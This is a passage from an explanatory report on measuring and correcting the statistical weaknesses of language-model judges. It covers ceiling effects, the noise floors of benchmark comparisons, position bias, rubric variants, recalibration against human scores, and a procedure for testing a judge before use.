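One remedy for a ceiling is censored regression, also called a Tobit model. It treats a score of 5 as "5 or more" on an underlying scale that has no upper end. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used it to check whether a ceiling had hidden changes in people's attitudes. In its first study, the Tobit and ordinary estimates were identical for the item with the most top scores, so a ceiling had not hidden changes. In its second study, where more people had moved to the top of the scale, the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones.

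Ordinal regression suits whole-number ratings better, because it estimates the thresholds between scores instead of assuming equal steps. The Rasch model is one version. With thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on a 1–5 scale, a judge that is one logit more lenient than another has these effects:

| Expected score from the stricter judge | Expected score from the more lenient judge | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
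| 3.00 | 3.87 | 0.87 |
| 4.48 | 4.79 | 0.31 |

A comparison of raw gains would show 0.56 points of favouritism, but the ordinal model correctly finds none because the judge's leniency is one logit in both rows. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) uses a model with ordered thresholds for judges' scores in automated tests of model behaviour. Economists have also adapted the difference-in-differences design to ordinal outcomes. Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, points out that the difference between two ordinal outcomes is not well defined and proposes an alternative. Hole and Ratcliffe (2025), in *Difference-in-differences with ordinal data*, offer another estimator.

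These models rely on assumptions about unobserved scores. If nearly every response gets a 5, the data reveal little about which responses would have scored higher on a longer scale. It is safer to include items whose scores have room to rise or fall, or to repeat the analysis on such items alone, as Kapetanovic and colleagues did in their test of prior scores.

A finding of favouritism can also depend on how the analysis treats the judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) first estimated one self-preference effect for all ten judges. When the researchers allowed the effect to differ between judges, the average stayed the same but was no longer significant on any dimension. Although the judges gave thousands of ratings, the estimate of the average effect still rests on a sample of only ten judges.

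### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

Papers on language models often report that a new system beats an older one by a few tenths of a point. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how large such a difference must be to be distinguishable from noise. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) on a 0–5 scale, three times per answer. The questions came from three public benchmarks and a set of questions that Anand selected because systems' scores on them differed widely.

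For one run per answer, the error variance of a system's average score is

E = A/nᵢ + B/nⱼ + C/(nᵢnⱼ)

where nᵢ is the number of questions and nⱼ the number of judges. A is the variance from systems doing better on some questions than on others, B the variance from judges favouring different systems, and C everything left over. The noise floor for a difference between two systems is 1.96 × √(2E).

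Adding questions reduces the terms with A and C but leaves B/nⱼ unchanged. With a single judge, even unlimited questions would leave a floor of 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark. Caching can also hide noise between repeated runs. Anand's software at first returned stored answers for 99.8% of repeated requests, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

With one judge and one run, the floors were:

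| Questions from | Number of questions | Noise floor (0–5 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 0.41 |
| MT-Bench | 80 | 0.54 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 0.61 |
| Anand's selected set | 30 | 1.24 |

The selected set has the highest floor partly because its scores cover more of the scale. Relative to the spread between systems, it was more precise than MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.

Anand also collected 60 published improvements that could be converted to a 0–5 scale. Their median was 0.28 points, below every floor in the table. Most came from benchmarks Anand had not measured, so the closest comparison uses the 17 improvements on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points, and all were below the MT-Bench floor.

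The floors depend on which models serve as judges. Three of the nine were a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of another judge. Removing them greatly reduced disagreement about which systems were better. If the true differences between systems stayed the same, Anand's figures imply an MT-Bench floor of about 0.4 for the six current judges, still more than twice the median improvement of 0.17.

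The floor also counts disagreement between judges as noise, which is right only if the claim is meant to hold for other judges. For the narrower claim that one judge scores one system higher than another, B drops out of the formula, and I estimate from the published variances that the MT-Bench floor would be about 0.26.

 The median improvement would fall below that floor as well.

In another respect the floors are too low, because a real difference exactly as large as the floor would reach statistical significance only about half the time. A real difference would have to be about 1.4 times the floor to be detected in 80% of studies. An improvement below the floor may still be real, but the reported scores are not enough to show that it is.

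The rating prompt affects precision too. On the same MT-Bench questions, Anand replaced a general 0–5 rubric with the benchmark's own prompt, which has a 1–10 scale and includes reference answers for some questions. The share of variance due to differences between systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, and the number of judges needed for a conventional level of reliability with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3. The prompt, the scale and the reference answers all changed together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

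### Systems scored under different prompts or judges

Anand's floors apply when the same judges score both systems on the same questions. A judge's overall severity then cancels out, because it lowers both averages equally. If a different judge scores each system, the difference in the judges' severity is added to the difference between the systems, and using more questions does not reduce that error.

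In the essay audit, the difference in severity between two judges drawn at random from a population like Sunkavalli's twelve has a standard deviation of about 90 points out of 1000. That is 0.45 points on a 0–5 scale, more than the median published improvement of 0.28. The difference in severity between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 is 0.67 points on the same scale. Changing the prompt can matter as much. The strict prompt that Song and colleagues gave their essay judges lowered scores by the equivalent of 0.76 points. Essay scores may not behave like scores for chatbot answers, so these figures are only a rough guide.

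If an older system averaged 4.0 under last year's judge and a new one averages 4.3 under this year's, the gap could come entirely from the change of judge. Rescoring the saved answers of both systems with one judge and one prompt removes this problem. If the old answers are lost but the old judge is still available, scoring a shared set of other texts with both judges gives an estimate of the average difference between their scores. Subtracting that difference corrects for average severity, but not for a judge's preference for one of the systems.

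Changing the judge usually affects the ranking of systems less than the size of the differences between them, as the two judges in *CoMPASS* illustrate. This holds mainly for systems that are far apart. The true averages of neighbouring systems in the top ten differed by about 0.01 points, and Anand estimates that a single judge would put such neighbours in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

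## Trials of ways to make ratings more robust

The simplest remedy is to score each text several times and average the scores. Repeating an identical prompt reduces only random variation, so researchers usually vary something that should not matter, such as the scale direction, the order of the rubric or the judge.

The score from one pass is a sum of four parts:

score in pass m = quality + shared bias + bias of pass m + noise in pass m

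Averaging two passes, one on the normal scale and one on the reversed scale, halves the variance of the noise if the noise is independent and equally large in both. Their biases cancel only to the extent that they run in opposite directions. If the normal scale adds 0.2 points and the reversed scale, after conversion, subtracts 0.2, the average is unbiased. If they add 0.3 and 0.1, the average is still 0.2 points too high. A judge that scores half a point too low in both passes also scores half a point too low on average.

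Averaging can also make endpoint scores rarer. Suppose a judge gives an excellent text a 5 in 60% of runs and a 4 in the rest. The average of two runs is 5 only if both are 5s, which happens 36% of the time. With three runs, this drops to 22%. The median of three runs is 5 in 65% of cases, so the median is better for counting top scores.

### Scoring in both directions

In their scale-reversal study, Kim and colleagues averaged each judge's normal score with its converted score from the reversed scale. Averaging raised agreement with human ratings of individual texts in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, compared with a single normal pass. The gains in Kendall's tau ranged from 0.003 to 0.040, and most were between 0.01 and 0.02. On three benchmarks that mark one of two answers as better, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations.

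The average uses two passes, though, so some of the gain could come from the second pass and not from the change of direction. Kim and colleagues checked this for their four open-weight judges by comparing the mixed pair with two normal passes. For the benchmarks with human ratings, the changes in tau were:

| Judge | SummEval: mixed pair against one normal pass | SummEval: mixed pair against two normal passes | BiGGen-Bench: mixed pair against one normal pass | BiGGen-Bench: mixed pair against two normal passes |
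| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.003 | −0.006 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.019 | 0.000 | +0.013 | −0.001 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | +0.021 | −0.001 | +0.013 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +0.019 | +0.003 | +0.009 | −0.003 |

With the number of passes held equal, mixing the directions gave no measurable benefit on human ratings, and it made Gemma slightly worse.

A second normal pass cannot explain the whole gain either, because Gemma repeats about 98% of its SummEval scores. Gemma's gain of 0.015 more likely comes from a difference in how the two comparisons handle ties. Averaging produces half-points that break ties, so some of the published improvement may come from finer scores rather than better judgement.

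Mixing directions helped in some cases when the judge had to identify the better answer. On RewardBench, the mixed pair beat two normal passes by 2.8 percentage points for Gemma and 2.1 for GPT-OSS 120B. But two reversed passes did about as well as the mixed pair, so the reversed scale seems to have worked better for these judges on that benchmark. The mixed pair was not reliably better than both alternatives in any of the 20 combinations.

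Scoring in both directions takes two passes instead of one. It makes the result less dependent on an arbitrary choice of direction, which is useful in itself, but the control gives little reason to expect more accurate ratings than two ordinary passes would produce.

### Changing the order of the rubric

Xu and colleagues scored each text ten times, listing the rubric's scores in a different order each time, and averaged the results. They compared this average with ten scores from the usual order. Varying the order reliably raised the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by 0.018 to 0.083, and never reliably lowered it. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced set of ten they had used to measure position preference. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%.

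The researchers conclude that the method helps only judges with a strong position preference. The results for GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, which improved on both datasets, fit that conclusion. The results for two other models fit it less well. Gemma 3 12B had the second strongest preference but improved on only one dataset, and GPT-OSS 120B had almost no preference but still gained 0.018 on SummEval.

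The comparison also gave the changed orders an advantage, because at temperature zero the runs in the usual order rarely produced fractional averages. For Qwen3.5 9B, raising the temperature increased the correlation on one dataset from 0.22 to 0.31 without weakening the model's position preference. Averaging varied scores can therefore help even when the variation doesn't come from changing the order. Ten sampled runs in the usual order would have been a better control.

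Changes to the wording take less computation than extra passes, but most did little to reduce the position preference. An instruction to ignore the order of the options left the preference at 99% of its original strength, and a step-by-step check left it at 92%. Adding two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, reduced it to 66%.

If a prompt asks for several criteria at once, varying the order of the rubric's scores does not correct for the order of the criteria. Xu and colleagues therefore varied the order of the criteria separately, with 8 or 12 passes per text. The correlation with human ratings rose reliably in 6 of 12 combinations.

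### Panels of models

Different models often have different biases, so combining ratings from several models can cancel some biases that would remain if one model rated repeatedly. Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined their judge versions in groups of three. When the three used different models and could also differ in prompt and scale, their mean absolute bias was 37% lower than that of single judges for sentiment and 35% lower for toxicity. When only the model differed, the reductions were 28% and 19%.

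If the three biases were independent and centred on zero, averaging them would shrink the typical bias by a factor of √3, or about 42%. The reduction for toxicity was only 19%, which suggests that the models share much of their bias under a given prompt and scale.

The gains are modest in absolute terms. A 37% reduction lowers the average sentiment bias from 0.07 to about 0.04 points on a 7-point scale, and a 35% reduction lowers the toxicity bias from 0.16 to about 0.10. These figures are for the error in the mean over all texts, not the error on a typical text. The first extra judge gave the largest improvement, and judges beyond the third added little.

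A panel cannot reveal the bias that its members share, such as the severity of nearly all the judges in Sunkavalli's essay audit.

### Splitting the rubric into yes-or-no criteria

Another approach is to replace the scale with a checklist. The judge decides whether a text meets each criterion, and software adds up the results. The judge then never has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4, and a text gets the top score if it meets every criterion.

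A judge's mistakes on a checklist still pull scores away from the endpoints. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its mistakes are independent, a flawless answer gets full marks only 60% of the time on ten criteria and 32% of the time on 22.

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, tested a checklist against four other methods. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, used five judges, all older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and four sets of expert-graded work: school essays, responses to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. The methods were:

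- Single rubric: one prompt with the task and a description of every score.
- Rewritten rubric: a model first expands and restructures the rubric.
- Checklist: a separate yes-or-no call for each required element, then a sum.
- Weighted subcriteria: a model breaks the rubric into smaller criteria, and software sets their weights using artificial examples.
- Optimised prompt: software searches for the prompt with the smallest error on artificial examples.

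The average errors over the five judges, as a fraction of the scale, were:

| Method | School essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA-ordering agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single rubric | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.168 | 0.058 |
| Rewritten rubric | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Checklist | – | – | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| Weighted subcriteria | 0.156 | 0.257 | – | – |
| Optimised prompt | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.190 |

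The checklist did best on the biology answers, but only because it helped the weaker judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, and the two smaller OpenAI models also improved. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o got worse, and GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.120 to 0.144. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble handling many criteria at once. With only 48 biology answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. On the agent records, all five judges did worse with the checklist.

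The biology questions also suited a checklist unusually well because experts had already written 1 to 22 specific elements for each one, whereas essay quality has no such list. Breaking the essay and safety rubrics into weighted subcriteria increased the error in all ten cases, although the increase for GPT-4.1 on essays was only 0.002.

Some of the worst results seem to reflect broken prompts rather than flaws in a method. On the agent records, four judges had the same error, 0.188, with the optimised prompt, which is unlikely unless the prompt made them all give nearly the same scores. The trial supports starting with a plain rubric, but it is weaker evidence that rewriting or optimising a prompt can never help. It also reports average errors, which do not show whether any method made judges use the endpoints more accurately.

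Scoring each criterion separately does not remove differences in severity between judges. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, 528 of which have their own scoring criteria, typically six per problem. Five judges scored each criterion separately, with partial credit allowed, yet their average scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. After the researchers fitted a statistical model with a leniency term for each judge, any single judge placed a tested model within three ranks of its position under all five.

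The adjustment needs no human scores, but it can correct only differences between judges. The five leniency terms must add up to zero, so the statistical model cannot detect leniency that all five judges share.

The scoring formula in Patel and colleagues' benchmark also creates a form of endpoint avoidance. It multiplies each criterion's score by the judge's stated confidence and averages the results. If a judge fully accepts every part of an answer but states a confidence of 0.9, the answer scores 0.9 instead of 1. Some of the 8.2-point difference may therefore reflect confidence rather than leniency.

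### Comparing two answers

A judge that only chooses the better of two answers uses no scale, so it has no endpoints to avoid, and its overall severity has no effect. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 questions, and ran every comparison with the answers in both orders.

Judges agreed about the systems far more when comparing them in pairs than when rating them. Reliability is the share of the variation in system averages that reflects real differences between systems. With one judge and unlimited questions, it would reach 0.986 for pairwise comparisons. For rubric scores, the corresponding limit was 0.60 to 0.79 with all nine of Anand's judges and 0.80 to 0.93 with the six current ones. The pairwise figure is less certain because only 11 systems had complete data and they covered a wide range of quality. Without the 2023 models, that figure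 was 0.954 or 0.974, depending on the order.

The judges also favoured whichever answer came first. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. The 8.6-point advantage is larger than the median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons, which was 7.0 points.

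How much this distorts a result depends on the design. If a new system always comes first, its win rate is on average 4.3 points (half of the 8.6) higher than it would be with both orders. If two systems each come first against the same baseline, the average advantage cancels out, but the advantage still varies between systems. The standard deviation of 7.3 would then leave a typical error of about 5 points in the difference between their win rates, though some of that variation is probably sampling noise.

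Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results corrects for position preference but takes twice as many judgments. In Anand's audit of papers that report comparisons scored by a judge, only 16% controlled for order. Even with both orders, 70% of the 53 published improvements were too small to distinguish from noise with a single judge.

Pairwise comparison also measures only relative quality. An answer can win even when both answers are bad, and its win rate depends on the baseline. A safety evaluator who needs to know how many conversations score at least 7 out of 10 for a harmful behaviour cannot get that number from comparisons alone.

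### Recalibrating against human scores

Researchers can use a sample of human scores to measure how far a judge's scores are from those of human raters, which they cannot do with averages and panels alone. They have people rate some of the texts, learn how the judge's scores relate to the human ones, and use that relationship to adjust the judge's scores for the remaining texts. Sunkavalli used the simplest version, correcting each essay judge's scores by a constant. A constant cannot fix compression, because that requires raising high scores and lowering low ones.

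Isotonic recalibration allows a different adjustment at each score, as long as a higher judge score never converts to a lower result. It finds the function g that minimises

Σ(xᵢ − g(yᵢ))²

where xᵢ is the human score and yᵢ the judge's score. In practice, the software replaces each judge score by the average human score of the texts that received it. If texts with a 3 have a human average of 3.4 and texts with a 4 have one of 3.2, it merges the two groups and gives both their combined average. Ordinal recalibration instead estimates the probability of each human score for a given judge score, and can return the most probable one.

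In this invented example, people gave each score from 1 to 5 equally often. Both judges stay between 2 and 4, but Judge A uses half-points and Judge B only whole numbers:

| Human score | Judge A | Judge A, recalibrated | Judge B | Judge B, recalibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

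Recalibration fully restores Judge A's endpoints because its scores distinguished all five levels, only over a narrower range. Judge B gave a 4 to both the true 4s and the true 5s, so no conversion of its scores can separate them. Changing all its 4s to 5s would make half of them wrong. Changing a random half would reproduce the human score distribution exactly, but half of the resulting 5s would still be wrong.

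GPT-5's ratings of the clock drawings show this problem in practice. The model gave 5s about equally often to drawings with a reference score of 4 and to drawings with a reference score of 5. Isotonic recalibration would turn those 5s into about 4.5, moving them away from the endpoint.

Judge B's probabilities might still have differed between the texts. If it gave "5" a probability of 0.30 for the true 5s and 0.10 for the true 4s, and gave "4" the rest, it would print a 4 for both. But the probability-weighted scores would be 4.3 and 4.1, which recalibration could separate. Averaging many sampled scores would show the same difference.

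Even if a judge model tells the texts apart fairly well, its ratings may still fall short of the endpoints after isotonic recalibration. The method replaces each rating with an average human score. If the judge is noisy, even its lowest rating maps to an average above 1, and its highest to an average below 5. These averages minimise squared error but do not reproduce the share of 1s and 5s that humans give.

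The labelled sample also needs enough texts at both ends of the rating scale. If 10% of texts deserve a 5, a random sample of 100 will contain only about ten 5s. Collecting more 5s helps, but the researcher must then weight the sample to match the real mix of texts. A new judge version or a new rating prompt requires a new sample.

### A mathematical limit on measured bias

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a guarantee instead of an empirical correction. If an irrelevant change of a tested kind, such as new formatting, affects one answer, the probability that the published scores move by more than a tolerance τ is at most δ. The method works as follows:

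1. The judge scores all the answers.
2. The researchers make many small changes that should not matter, have the judge score the answers again, and calculate the root-mean-square change, Δ.
3. They pull every score toward a central value: new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × centre. This multiplies Δ by α.
4. They add random noise, up to a limit that depends on τ, δ and the number of scores.

The guarantee requires

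τ > αΔ × √(2/δ)

For δ = 0.01, the square root is about 14. If irrelevant changes move a judge's scores by 0.5 points and the tolerance is also 0.5, α must be below 0.071. The four-point range of a 1-to-5 scale then shrinks to less than 0.3 points.

The method therefore cannot make the model use the endpoints again, and it compresses the ratings further. It also shrinks the real differences between answers by the same factor as the bias. If new formatting reverses the order of two answers before the shrinking, it still does so afterwards. In the extreme case of α = 0, every answer gets the same score and the guarantee holds perfectly.

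The guarantee comes from making the scores less responsive to everything, not from the noise. The theorem sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum, and Feuer and colleagues note that less noise makes the scores more useful.

In trials with four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot questions, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. This shows that the noise did limited damage to the rankings, but it is not evidence that the new rankings were more accurate. It is also unclear how strict the test was, because the paper gives the tolerance as 0.5 in its abstract and 0.05 in its description of the experiments.

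The guarantee covers only the batch of answers and the kinds of change that the researchers tested. It extends to unknown biases only if their effect is no larger than the measured one. It also assumes that Δ is exact, but in practice Δ is estimated from a limited number of changes and may be too low. Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the resulting scores are accurate.

### A test procedure

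The following procedure tests a judge before its scores go into a study. It takes six passes, which is 1,200 calls to the judge for 200 texts. The texts should resemble those in the study, have human scores from at least two people, and include about 40 texts at each end of the scale. The software should also be checked beforehand to make sure it is not returning stored answers, for example by confirming that every response has its own identifier.

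1. Repeat. Run the planned rating prompt twice with identical settings. Record the repeat agreement and the difference between the two means. If the judge often disagrees with itself, plan to average several runs.

2. Reword. Write a second prompt with the same meaning, have someone else confirm that the meaning is the same, and run it twice. Calculate the agreement between the first run of each prompt, then subtract it from the average of the two prompts' repeat agreements. The result is the loss due to wording. With 200 texts, an agreement rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so a loss of two or three points may be chance. Report the mean shift as well.

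3. Reverse. Swap the meanings of the numbers and rewrite every rule that mentions a score, so that "give a 5 only if" becomes "give a 1 only if". Run this prompt twice, convert the scores back, and make the same calculation as for the reworded prompt. If the direction matters, compare both versions with the human scores before choosing one or averaging them.

4. Check the endpoints. For each human score, count how often the judge gave each possible score. Look at the top and bottom separately. With 40 texts at one end, the share that the judge scores correctly has a margin of error of up to 15 points. Then compare the texts that people gave a 5 with those they gave a 4. If the judge's average scores for the two groups differ clearly, recalibration may help. If they don't, the judge needs clearer criteria, scored examples or more information, or a different model has to do the job. Test any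 such change on texts that played no part in choosing it.

5. Report. Publish the full rating prompt, the exact model version, the settings, the number of runs, and the results of the four tests, including the share of scores at each end. For a comparison between systems, add the smallest difference that the design could detect. In Anand's audit, 91% of papers named the judge model, but only 39% gave its version, 46% reported any uncertainty and 20% stated whether they had repeated the evaluation.
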